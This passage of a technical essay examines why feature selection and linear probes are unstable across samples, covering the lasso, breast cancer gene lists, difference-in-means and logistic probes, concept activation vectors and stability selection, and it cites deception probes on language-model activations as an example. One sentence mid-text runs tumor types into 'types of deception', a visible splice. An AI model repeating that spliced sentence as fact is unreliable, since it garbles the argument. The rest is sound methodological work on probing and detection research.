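This misleads the lasso because putting weight on x₃ can lower the penalty. If x₃ gets a small positive weight w, the weights on x₁ and x₂ can each fall by ⅔w with almost no change in the predictions. The sum of absolute weights rises by w and falls by 4w/3, so the penalty falls by αw/3. A little of the noise e also enters the predictions, which adds w²/18 to the loss (half the average squared error). For small w, the penalty falls by more than the loss rises, because the first change is proportional to w and the second to w². The best choice is w =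 3α, as long as α is below ⅔, so lowering α reduces the weight on x₃ but doesn't remove it for any positive α. With α = 0.1 and unlimited data, the lasso returns weights of 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3, when the true ones are 2, 3 and 0.

If the first true weight is −2 instead of 2, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and the lasso leaves x₃ out, given a suitable penalty. Giving x₃ a positive weight would reduce the penalty on x₂ but increase the penalty on x₁ by the same amount, and x₃'s own weight would add to the penalty.

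Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed set of features, a slightly stricter version of the condition guarantees that the lasso's probability of selecting exactly the right features, with the right signs, approaches 1 as the sample grows. If the condition keeps failing as the sample grows, no penalty can bring that probability to 1, even if the penalty is chosen with hindsight for each sample. Under further assumptions, the guarantee also holds when there are many more features than examples, but Zhao and Yu did not prove that the condition is necessary in that case.

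The condition is easy to satisfy when very few features are relevant. With 20 relevant features, it is guaranteed if every pairwise correlation is below 1/39, or about 0.026, which is a strict requirement for real data. Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices and counted how often the condition held. With 32 features, it held in 83% of cases if 4 were relevant and in 22% if 8 were. With 256 features, 64 of them relevant, it never held in 1,000 draws. Random matrices are a poor model of any particular dataset, so these figures indicate only that the condition shouldn't be assumed to hold.

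In the three-feature example, the lasso makes the same mistake in every large sample, so its list is wrong but reproducible. The lists change when the condition fails for different features in different samples. This can happen even if all features are independent in the population, because small samples contain chance correlations. In the earlier example with 4,096 features and 100 examples, when we predict a useless feature from the 20 real ones within the sample, the signed total of the coefficients has a standard deviation of about √(20/79), or 0.50. The total falls outside −1 to 1 for nearly 5% of useless features, or roughly 190, and a new sample produces a different 190. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation drops to 0.14 and the expected number of violations is practically zero.

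### The breast cancer signatures

The best-documented case of unstable selection comes from cancer research. In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues used microarrays to measure the activity of thousands of genes in breast tumors. They ranked the genes by how well their activity correlated with whether the patient developed metastases within five years, and used the top 70 to predict the outcome for other patients. Other groups published their own lists of predictive genes, but the lists overlapped very little, and one list of 456 genes had only 17 in common with another of 231.

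Studies may select different genes because they use different patients, chips or statistical methods. To rule out these explanations, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, repeatedly applied van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's data, using 96 patients and 5,852 genes. They drew random subsets of 77 patients and selected the top 70 genes from each. Any two subsets had at least 58 patients in common, but their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When they drew patients with replacement (the bootstrap) to imitate independent samples, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes, compared with 0.8 expected by chance.

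Even 12.2 is probably too high. The bootstrap resamples the 96 patients as if they were the whole population, so a correlation that arose by chance among them tends to reappear in every draw.

Ein-Dor and colleagues then tested whether the top 70 genes predicted better than lower-ranked genes. They trained classifiers on genes ranked 71–140, 141–210 and so on, and found seven other sets that predicted as well as the first, one of them from ranks 701–770. They repeated this for 1,000 random divisions of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In over 70% of the divisions, one or more lower-ranked sets predicted at least as well as the top 70, and on average there were about four such sets.

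With only 19 test patients, one mistake changes the error rate by five percentage points. The ranking contains more than 80 sets of 70 genes, so some will match the top set's error rate by luck. The experiment is therefore better evidence that many sets predict about equally well than that any two predict exactly equally well.

In the data Ein-Dor and colleagues analyzed, 1,234 genes were related to survival after correction for multiple testing. The strongest had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, and the noise in each correlation was about 0.1, so chance differences between samples could move a gene hundreds of places in the ranking. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggest that mixed patient groups make the ranking less stable. If a gene matters in only one type of tumor, its correlation with survival depends on how many patients in the sample have that type. A dataset that mixes several types of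 deception could have the same effect on features that respond to only one of them.

Michiels and colleagues reanalyzed the same study independently. They drew 78 of its 97 patients at random 500 times and listed the 50 genes most correlated with the outcome each time. In total, 564 different genes made at least one list. Only 14 of the 70 published genes appeared on more than half of the lists, as did 10 genes that were not in the published signature. Two draws shared about 63 patients on average, so lists from entirely separate patients would have varied more. (Counting how often each feature survives such draws is also the basis of stability selection, which turns the diagnosis into a remedy.)

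### How many patients would be enough

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated how large a study would have to be. Their method resembles the ranking example above, but instead of 20 equally good features it uses features whose true correlations range from strong to negligible.

The calculation starts with the Fisher score z of every gene. The variance of the measured scores is the variance V of the true scores plus the noise variance 1/(n − 3), so subtracting the noise variance gives V. If the true scores follow a normal distribution, V and the noise variance are enough to model a study of any size. A gene with a given true score has some probability p of appearing on the list in one study and p² of appearing on the lists of two independent studies. Averaging p² over all genes and dividing by the share of genes on a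 list gives the expected overlap. One then increases n until the overlap is as large as desired.

Suppose the genes' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, which is realistic for breast cancer, and each study lists the top 1% of genes. The correlation between the scores from two studies is V/(V + 1/(n − 3)), where V is the variance of the true scores and n is the number of patients per study. For half the list to reappear, the correlation must be about 0.90, which requires roughly 2,400 patients per study. With 100 patients per study, the correlation is 0.26 and the overlap is about 3%. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that a typical overlap of 50% would take several thousand patients.

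A feature ranking measured from one sample tends to match the true ranking better than it matches a ranking from another sample, because the second sample adds its own noise. In six cancer datasets, Zuk and colleagues found that the expected overlap between a measured list and the true list reached about 50% at around 1,000 patients. The studies behind those datasets had a few hundred patients at most.

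The calculation assumes that noise is independent from gene to gene, which is doubtful for genes that are active together. This should mainly affect how much the overlap varies around its average. In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) checked the overlap more directly by pooling eight breast cancer datasets into one with 1,372 patients and comparing the top 100 genes from random samples. The average overlap was 1.3% with 100 patients and 16.6% with 600. Kim considers this a good match for the earlier prediction of 20% overlap with 500 to 800 patients. However, two random samples of 600 from the same 1,372 patients share about 260 of them. Separate samples would probably have agreed less, so the estimate of several thousand patients may be somewhat optimistic.

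### Equally good predictions from different features

Kim also compared predictions, and here the agreement was much higher. Classifiers trained on different samples of 100 patients gave the same prediction for 83% of test patients. With 200 patients the figure was 91%, and with 500 it was 97%. (These classifiers used every gene below a significance threshold instead of the top 100, and their training samples also had patients in common, so the figures are not strictly comparable with those for the lists.)

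Even with 500 training patients, the classifiers got about 35% of predictions wrong, although they agreed with each other on 97% of patients. Two classifiers with that error rate would agree on only 55% of patients if they made their mistakes independently. To agree as often as they did, they must have shared about 95% of their mistakes. This is probably because genes that are active together give similar information about a patient, whichever ones a classifier uses.

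Unstable selection sometimes reduces accuracy, but not always. In the first example, where 20 of the 4,096 features are real, a classifier that adds up the 20 selected features would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 82% if all 20 were real. Now suppose that 1,000 of the features are real, each still with a correlation of 0.2. With 100 examples, practically all of the top 20 are real, and the classifier reaches 82%. Yet the lists selected from two samples share only 0.4 features on average, even fewer than in the first example, because there are so many real features to choose from.

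Two such classifiers would still disagree on about 30% of cases, because their features are independent within each class and so are their mistakes. Kim's classifiers were less accurate but agreed far more often. How often classifiers with different features agree on individual cases therefore depends heavily on how much information those features share.

A list of genes that predicts well does not necessarily contain the best targets for treatment. Ein-Dor and colleagues warned against assuming that the top 70 genes were the main candidates for drug targets, because the lower-ranked sets contained known cancer genes such as NRAS, at rank 260.

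Defenders of the signatures replied that different lists might still reflect the same biological processes. Drier and Domany (2011), in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer*, tested this for the 70-gene signature and a rival 76-gene signature. After correcting for the number of processes they examined, they found that both lists clearly represented only cell proliferation, which doctors had long known to predict the outcome. They also found that an earlier claim of wider agreement relied on pathways that each had only one gene on the 70-gene list.

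A probe that selects 20 latents from a sparse autoencoder may detect deception well, but hundreds of other latents might have worked equally well. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that these 20 are the model's "deception features".

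## Why a learned direction changes from sample to sample

A difference-in-means direction changes from sample to sample because each class average contains sampling noise, and small errors in thousands of coordinates add up to a large one. This happens even though the direction uses every coordinate of the activations, which leaves no list of selected features to change between samples. A logistic probe has the same problem, and it also has to learn from the sample which coordinates are noisy.

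### Agreement between two differences in means

Let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference between the true class means, and let S be its squared length. A team that averages n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples gets δ plus an error ε. Averaging n examples divides the variance of each coordinate by n, so the expected squared length of ε is

N = tr(Σ)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where tr(Σ) is the variance within a class, added up over all coordinates. (If the classes have different variances, N is tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₂)/n₂.)

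Two teams with independent samples get δ + ε_A and δ + ε_B. The two errors are nearly perpendicular to δ and to each other, so, as with split halves, the expected agreement is approximately

r = S/(S + N)

Doubling both samples halves N, which gives the Spearman–Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r).

By the same reasoning, the cosine between one team's direction and the true one is √r. If two teams' directions have an agreement of 0.25, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the true direction.

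If the texts come in pairs, such as a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic, the estimate is the average of the n within-pair differences. The noise is then

N = tr(Σ_Δ)/n

where Σ_Δ is the covariance of those differences. Whatever the two texts of a pair have in common cancels. If the correlation between them is 0.9 in every coordinate, N is a tenth of what it would be for unrelated texts, so pairing is worth as much as collecting ten times as many examples.

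For example, suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class. Suppose also that the true class means are 4 apart, so S = 4² = 16. With 50 unpaired examples per class, N = 4,096 × 2/50 = 164. The agreement is 16/180, or 0.09, so the two directions are about 85 degrees apart.

The probe still classifies new texts fairly well. The δ part of its direction places the average scores of the two classes on opposite sides of the midpoint, each 8 units away. The standard deviation of scores within a class equals the length of the estimated vector, √180, or 13.4. The probe therefore classifies a new text correctly with probability Φ(8/13.4) = 72%, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The following table repeats the calculation for larger samples. Its last column gives the share of new texts on which two probes trained on independent samples would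 disagree.

| Examples per class | Agreement of directions | Accuracy | Disagreement on texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 72% | 38% |
| 200 | 0.28 | 86% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 95% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 0.91 | 97% | 2% |

Even the true direction would reach only 98% accuracy. A probe trained on 1,000 examples per class is almost that accurate, but a second sample of the same size would give a direction about 49 degrees away from the first. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples per class adds only two percentage points of accuracy, while the agreement between directions from different samples rises from 0.66 to 0.91. A team that stops collecting data when accuracy levels off will therefore usually stop too early to get a reproducible direction.

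### Noise that lies in few dimensions

The example understates the agreement to expect in real language models, because it spreads the noise evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. In real activations, a few directions usually account for most of the variance. If the noise in the example were confined to 100 dimensions, still with variance 1 in each, N would fall from 164 to 4 and the agreement with 50 examples per class would be 0.80. This is consistent with the English sentiment directions of Said and colleagues, which reached an agreement of 0.74 to 0.87 with about 30 pairs in each half.

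Concentrated noise also makes chance agreement more likely. The typical cosine between two independent noise vectors is 1/√k, where

k = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²)

is the effective number of dimensions. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction. If a single direction has half of all the variance, k is at most 4, and two pure-noise directions have a typical cosine of 0.5 or more in absolute value. The usual baseline for random directions, 0.016 for 4,096 coordinates, is then far too low. A better baseline is the cosine between two directions computed after shuffling the labels within each sample, because these directions contain the same kind of noise but no signal.

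A single dominant direction can also make a difference-in-means probe much less accurate while barely changing the agreement. Suppose we add to the worked example one coordinate that has variance 1,000 and measures something irrelevant, such as text length. With 50 examples per class, N rises from 164 to 204 and the agreement falls only from 0.09 to 0.07. But the accuracy falls from 72% to about 54%, because any weight the probe puts on the new coordinate by chance is multiplied by that coordinate's large variation. Logistic regression can learn to give the coordinate almost no weight, which would make a better probe.

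### Many hyperplanes fit the same examples

A linear probe in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and the threshold. Choosing them to give n training examples any desired scores means solving n linear equations, which is possible when n is at most d + 1, unless the activations are affinely dependent. The probe can then fit any labels, including random ones. With 100 examples and 4,096 dimensions, perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything.

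Many different weight vectors also fit the training data equally well. Adding a vector to the weights changes none of the training scores if the vector is perpendicular to all 100 training activations, and such vectors span 3,996 dimensions. New texts do vary in those dimensions, so the modified probes may give them quite different scores.

The L2 penalty determines which solution the probe learns. Weight in the 3,996 dimensions orthogonal to the training activations adds to the penalty without reducing the loss, so the best probe has no weight there. Its weight vector is therefore a linear combination of the 100 training activations. A second team's weight vector is a linear combination of its own 100 activations, which is one reason the two vectors differ.

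The strength of the penalty determines which combination the probe uses. If the penalty α is very large, the weights are close to zero and every predicted probability is close to ½. For balanced classes, the loss then falls fastest in the direction of the difference between the sample means, and setting the total gradient to zero gives

w ≈ (μ̂⁺ − μ̂⁻)/(4α)

A heavily penalized logistic probe is practically a difference-in-means probe. If the penalty α is close to zero and the classes are separable, the weights approach the maximum-margin direction. This direction depends only on the examples nearest to the boundary, so replacing a few of them can change it a lot. The reproducibility of a logistic probe, and how it compares with that of a difference-in-means probe, therefore depends on the penalty.

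With more data, a lightly penalized probe can learn which directions are noisy. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides the signal along each principal direction of the noise by the variance in that direction, so the irrelevant coordinate with variance 1,000 would get almost no weight. But these variances are estimated from the sample, and the directions that happen to vary least in the sample are scaled up the most.

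Inverting estimated variances introduces more error than one might expect. In the earlier example with equal noise in every direction, suppose there are 4,096 examples per class, or 8,192 in total, which is twice the number of dimensions. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but random matrix theory predicts that the sample variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Inverting them multiplies some directions by nearly 12 and others by about a third, although all should be treated equally. The directions that are multiplied most change with each new sample.

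For this kind of noise, using the estimated inverse multiplies the expected agreement by 1 − d/n, where n is the total number of examples. Here that factor is 0.5. The difference in means has an agreement of 0.89 and an accuracy of 97%, compared with 0.44 and 91% for the reweighted version. Equal noise is the worst case for reweighting because the covariance contains no useful information. If a few irrelevant directions dominate, the reweighted probe can be much more accurate than the difference in means, though its weights may still be less reproducible. A moderate penalty reduces the harm by limiting how much the probe can boost directions with little variance.

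Because the penalized loss has a single minimum, the random seed matters only if it changes the training examples or the optimizer stops before reaching that minimum. Stopping too soon is easy to overlook because the training loss may stop falling noticeably long before the weights settle. Suppose gradient descent starts from random weights, with a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of α = 0.001. In the 3,996 unused dimensions, only the penalty changes the weights, and each step shrinks them by 0.01%, so 90% of the random starting weight remains after 1,000 steps. Starting with all weights at zero removes this problem.

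### Weights and patterns

Even with unlimited data, a probe's weights generally don't point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. The classic explanation comes from brain imaging, where researchers had been reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. A probe's weight vector is what Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call a filter in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A filter extracts a signal from the data, whereas a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement channel.

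In their simplest example, channel 1 records the signal plus a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, but the pattern is (1, 0) because the signal appears only in channel 1.

A second example has noise in both channels. The class means are 1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and identical in channel 2. The noise has variance 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30 between them. The inverse-covariance formula gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1 even though it carries no information about the class on its own. Adding channel 2 again cancels some of the noise, because noise that raises channel 1 tends to lower channel 2.

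Suppose a second dataset is the same except that the covariance is +0.30. The concept still affects the activations in the same way, and the pattern is still (1, 0). But the best weights are now proportional to (1, −2), and their cosine with the old weights is −0.6. Each probe is 99% accurate on its own dataset, but the first probe's accuracy drops to 81% on the second dataset because its weight on channel 2 now adds noise instead of removing it. A probe that uses only channel 1 is 93% accurate on both datasets.

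A probe's weights can change between datasets even when both samples are large, because they depend on how the other things that vary in the texts are correlated. Writing prompts about different topics or in a different style changes those correlations. The difference in means depends on them only through sampling error, but it does change if something irrelevant, like length, differs between the classes on average.

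Haufe and colleagues also show how to get the pattern from the weights. For a single probe it is

a = Σ_x w / Var(w·x)

where Σ_x is the covariance of all the activations. In the first dataset, this turns the weights (1, 2) back into a multiple of (1, 0). Weights and pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is hardly ever true of real activations.

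Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction on image classifiers, using the difference in means as the pattern. For a yes-or-no concept, regressing the activations on the label gives the same direction. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and found a "true" direction by comparing each image's activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three controlled datasets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier), but those weights separated the classes better.

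The comparison somewhat favors the difference in means, because the "true" direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. That direction is the right standard for measuring how adding the concept changes the activations, but not for choosing a detector, where the weights performed better.

### How concept activation vectors vary

In research on image classifiers, a probe's direction is called a concept activation vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the term for the direction perpendicular to the boundary between examples of a concept, such as photos of striped objects, and random examples. Random examples are easy to get, but each draw gives a different vector. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) worked out how quickly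 this variation shrinks.

Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and increased the number of random examples, M. For the difference in means, the total variance of the vector is exactly tr(Σ)/M, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random examples, so doubling M halves the variance. They prove that the variance also falls in proportion to 1/M for penalized logistic regression and support vector machines, provided that M is large enough and some technical conditions hold.

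They computed 50 vectors for each value of M, the number of examples, from 10 to 300 and repeated this ten times, using models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/M throughout. However, the curves they fitted have the form a/M + b, and the floor b is sometimes large. If the variance fell exactly as 1/M, going from 10 to 300 examples would reduce it by a factor of 30. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the fitted curves imply a factor of about 21 for the difference in means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for a support vector machine.

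The theorems apply in the limit of very large M, and 300 examples may be too few to approach it. The support vector machine's variance may also have a floor, because its optimizer processes the examples in random order and can stop before reaching the minimum. A team using one of these classifiers therefore can't count on halving the variance by doubling the number of random examples.

On the model for tables, Wenkmann and Garreau also changed the random seed that sets a logistic probe's starting weights, and this had almost no effect. Pahde and colleagues, however, found that classifier weights depended on the seed when data were scarce. The two results are compatible if Pahde and colleagues' seed affected which examples were chosen, or if their optimizer stopped before converging, so that the seed still influenced the weights. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiment, a stronger penalty reduced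 the total variance of the weights, but this can happen merely because the penalty shortens the whole vector.

The more important limitation is that the main analysis holds the concept examples fixed, whereas a second team would normally collect its own. The noise from those examples remains however many random examples are used. In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions, 50 concept examples and unlimited random ones give N = 4,096/50 = 82, so the agreement between two teams can't exceed 0.16. It is already 0.157 with 1,000 random examples, and beyond that point only more concept examples help. In an additional experiment by Wenkmann and Garreau, the vectors did become more stable with more concept examples.

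Researchers often use the vector to compute a TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score. For the "striped" direction and the class "zebra", this is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the direction would raise the model's zebra score. A TCAV score near 1 means that stripes push the model towards "zebra", and 0.5 means no consistent effect.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the TCAV score often stayed unstable even as the vector became stable. The size of the effect on each image also became more stable, but the score depends only on the effect's sign. Suppose the effect is clearly positive for 60 of 100 zebra images and almost zero for the other 40. A tiny rotation of the vector can then move the score anywhere between 0.6 and 1. Similar images respond to a rotation in the same way, so their signs tend to flip together and the flips don't average out.

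This can't be the whole explanation. As the vector becomes more precise, the sign of an image's effect will eventually stop changing unless the effect is exactly zero, so only images with zero effect could keep the score unstable forever. Results for a text classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, suggest that part of the instability arose because the vector itself had not settled. In one layer, the fitted floor for the variance of the TCAV score was 0.023 with logistic regression, or a standard deviation of 0.15. With the difference in means, both the score and the vector had a floor of practically zero.

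For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. But each run then has fewer examples and a noisier vector. Because a purely random vector would give a score of about 0.5 on average, the averaged score may be reproducible but too close to 0.5. For a stable direction, they recommend using the difference in means and putting all the examples into one run.

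### A proposed test for stable probes

It would be useful to know in advance whether a probe will be stable. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test based on the matrix

Γ = E[hhᵀ]

where h is the activation. The eigenvectors of Γ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the average squared activation along its direction. The test takes the k directions with the largest eigenvalues and computes the eigengap, which is the difference between the k-th eigenvalue and the next one. It then compares the gap with Δ, the error in the sample estimate of Γ. Huang's rule is that a probe is stable if Δ is smaller than the gap.

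Some methods choose directions by how much the activations vary along them. If the second- and third-largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, a little noise can swap their order, and a method that keeps the top two directions will then keep a different one. Huang derives a bound on the angle between the true and estimated subspaces, sin Θ ≤ Δ/gap, and a related bound on the share of cases in which a probe's decision changes. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 examples from two kinds of artificial distribution, the angles stayed within the bound. Huang did not test the bound on activations from a real network.

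The bound is not correct as stated. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 2 and 1, and a sample gives estimates of 1.4 and 1.6. The gap is 1 and the error is 0.6, so the top direction counts as stable under the rule. But the two directions have swapped order in the sample, so the estimated top direction is at 90 degrees to the true one. To rule out such swaps, the error must be less than half the gap. Huang's calculation of the required sample size uses half the gap, but the pass-or-fail rule doesn't. The simulations probably didn't reveal the problem because random errors rarely take the worst possible form.

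Γ doesn't contain the labels, which is a more basic problem than the factor of two and would remain after correcting it. The test gives the same result on a dataset whether the probe is meant to detect deception, sentiment or randomly assigned labels. Huang argues that Γ captures the directions relevant to the task, but this holds only if the classes differ along directions where the activations are large.

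The test can pass even when the chosen direction doesn't separate the classes, as in the example with one irrelevant coordinate of variance 1,000. With k = 1 and the midpoint between the classes at zero, the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 and the next is 5, so the gap is 995. With 2,000 examples, the error is below 100 and the test passes easily. But the chosen direction is the irrelevant coordinate, where the classes don't differ and the best possible probe is right only half the time. Huang's bound on decisions still holds in a sense, because it compares the probe only with the best probe inside the chosen subspace. It also assumes that the best weights inside that subspace are known, so it leaves out the noise in learning them.

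A good probe can also fail the test. Without the irrelevant coordinate, the average squared activation is 5 along the true class direction and 1 along every other, so the gap is 4. With 1,000 examples per class, noise alone raises a sample eigenvalue from its true value of 1 to about 5.9, so the error is at least 4.9, which is larger than the gap. The difference-in-means probe therefore fails the test, although it is 95% accurate and has an agreement of 0.66. Huang acknowledges that a probe can be stable without meeting the condition.

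In practice, estimating Δ for the test requires splitting the data into two halves. A team could then train a probe on each half and compare the two probes directly. This comparison takes the labels into account and doesn't require assuming where the concept lies.

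## Stability selection

Michiels and colleagues counted how often each gene was selected when they resampled the patients in a breast cancer study. Stability selection uses this kind of count to choose features. It runs a selector on many random halves of the data and keeps only the features selected in most of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the method in *Stability Selection* (2009) and proved a limit on how many irrelevant features it keeps on average.

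### The procedure

The method works with any selector, such as the lasso or a ranking that keeps the top 20 features:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half for every penalty in a chosen range, and record which features it picks at each penalty.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times.
4. For each feature and penalty, compute the selection probability, which is the share of halves in which the selector picked the feature. Take the feature's highest value over all penalties.
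5. Keep the features whose highest value reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

An ordinary lasso needs a well-chosen penalty, but the right value depends on how noisy the labels are, which is hard to estimate when there are more features than examples. Stability selection uses a range of penalties instead, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the exact range makes little difference.

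Stability selection requires only modest extra computation. When features outnumber examples, the lasso's running time grows with the square of the number of examples, so fitting it to half the data takes a quarter as long as a full fit. Fitting it to a hundred halves takes as long as 25 full fits, or about three times as long as tenfold cross-validation.

### The bound on false selections

Suppose there are p features, and the selector picks q of them on an average half, counting every feature it picks at any penalty in the range. Let V be the number of irrelevant features that reach the threshold. For thresholds above ½, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

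E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where E(V) is the average of V over repeated datasets. The researcher can set q directly, by stopping the lasso once it has picked q features.

For example, suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 latents, the selector picks 50 per half, and the threshold is 0.9. The bound is 2,500/(0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.19 expected false selections, so at least 81% of datasets would give a list with no irrelevant latents. Either picking 100 latents per half or lowering the threshold to 0.6 would alone raise the bound to 0.76.

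The proof bounds the probability that the selector picks an irrelevant feature on both of two halves of the data that share no examples. On one half, the selector picks any particular irrelevant feature with probability at most q/p. The halves are independent, so it picks the feature on both with probability at most (q/p)², which is about 9 in a million in the example.

If a feature has a selection probability of 0.9, the selector misses it on each half of a random split 10% of the time, so it must pick the feature on both halves in at least 80% of splits. In general, a feature that reaches the threshold π is picked on both halves in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of splits. For an irrelevant feature, this fraction averages at most (q/p)² over datasets. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean m reaches t with probability at most m/t, so an irrelevant feature reaches the threshold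 with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over at most p irrelevant features gives the bound.

The q/p in the first step requires two assumptions. The first, which is nearly always safe, is that the selector does no worse than guessing, meaning it picks at least as large a share of the relevant features as of the irrelevant ones. The second is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, so swapping any of them would not change the selector's chances of picking them. This is doubtful for real data, because the selector is much more likely to pick an irrelevant latent that is correlated with relevant ones than a latent that is active on unrelated texts.

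Meinshausen and Bühlmann checked the bound on two real sets of features, one of 660 DNA motif scores and one of 4,088 genes, with simulated outcomes so that they knew which features mattered. They report that false selections stayed well controlled at their target of 2.5, although the formula allows 4 with the settings they give. They drew the relevant features at random, whereas Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, built datasets with one or five irrelevant features that were strongly correlated with the relevant ones. Stability selection exceeded a nearly identical bound in 21 of their 240 settings. In one of those settings, the selector picked the irrelevant feature on 61% of halves of the data.

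### What the guarantee costs

The bound limits how many irrelevant features get through, but not how many relevant ones are lost. To see how large the loss can be, return to the earlier example in which 20 of 4,096 features have a true correlation of 0.2 with the label and the selector keeps the top 20. With 300 examples, each half has only 150, so the measured correlations are noisier and the cutoff for the top 20 rises from 0.18 to 0.24. To make the cutoff on 60% of halves, a feature needs a measured correlation of about 0.25 in the full dataset, which is well above its true value. The same normal approximation as before gives these averages for a threshold of 0.6:

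| Examples | Plain top 20: real features | Plain top 20: useless features | Stability selection: real features | Stability selection: useless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 12.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 18.1 | 0.00 |

Stability selection removes nearly all the useless features, but with 100 examples it usually returns an empty list.

Stability selection doesn't necessarily make the lists of selected features more reproducible. With 300 examples, each real feature has an 18% chance of reaching the threshold in one team's sample and, independently, the same chance in another's. Two teams' lists therefore share on average only 0.6 of their 3.5 features (17%), whereas two plain top-20 lists share 8.3 of 20 (42%). The method only tests whether a feature is still selected when the same dataset is resampled, and these resamples give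 more similar results than separate datasets do.

With 1,000 examples, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the number of real features kept here from 18 to 12. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, however, found that thresholds in this range tend to give very similar results, which is plausible when most features are either clearly strong or clearly useless.

The bound is also very loose in this example. It limits the expected number of useless features to 0.49, but with 300 examples the actual expected number is 0.04. Letting the selector pick 60 features per half would keep about 7.5 real features and 0.6 useless ones, which is better for most purposes, but the bound would then guarantee only an average of at most 4.4 useless ones.

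### Finding six genes among 4,088

Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrated the method with data on riboflavin (vitamin B2) production in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. They had 115 samples, each with a production rate and the activity of 4,088 genes. To create features that were certainly irrelevant, they left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of all the others across samples. They used the same shuffle for all the shuffled genes, so these genes lost any connection to riboflavin production but kept their correlations with each other.

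A lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Changing the penalty would not have solved the problem, because only three of the six intact genes stood out from the noise, and the lasso could not select all six without also selecting many shuffled ones. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann plotted selection probabilities instead of weights, at least four of the intact genes stood out clearly.

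To separate all six, they used a variant called the randomised lasso. On each half, it multiplies every feature's penalty by a random factor, between 1 and 5 in this experiment. Doing this once would be pointless, but repeating it many times exposes irrelevant features that the lasso selects only because they can replace relevant ones at a smaller penalty.

In the earlier example with three features, the lasso always selected the irrelevant x₃ because a unit of weight on it saved ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3 units on the relevant x₁ and x₂. With random factors f₁, f₂ and f₃ on the penalties, x₃ saves money only if

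⅔f₁ + ⅔f₂ > f₃

If each factor is 1 or 5 with equal probability, this is true in five of the eight combinations. The selection probability of x₃ therefore falls from 1 to 0.625, while x₁ and x₂ stay at 1 if the basic penalty is small. A threshold of 0.9 now removes x₃, but a threshold of 0.6 does not.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can recover exactly the right features even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The result requires that the real effects are large enough, that the threshold is close enough to 1 (the theorem gives no specific value), and that no small group of features is nearly redundant, which rules out near-duplicates.

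The riboflavin result comes from one shuffle of one dataset, and the six genes were chosen at random from the 200 most strongly correlated with production, so they were easier to find than typical genes. The broader evidence comes from 64 simulated settings, each run 100 times. Stability selection recovered at least as many relevant features without error as the selector it used, except when all features were independent, where the two did about equally well. In the tests on motifs and genes, it found nearly as many relevant features as the cross-validated lasso, with far fewer false ones.

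### Complementary pairs

The proof of the bound compares two halves with no examples in common, but the original procedure draws each half separately. Shah and Samworth (2018), in *Variable selection with error control*, instead split the examples at random into two halves, run the selector on both, and repeat with new splits. Fifty splits give 100 halves, and the selection probability is again the share of halves on which the selector picks the feature.

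The original bound strictly applies only if one uses every possible half of the data, and 100 examples have about 10²⁹ halves, too many to use in practice. With complementary pairs, the bound holds for any number of splits, even one, so it covers what people actually compute.

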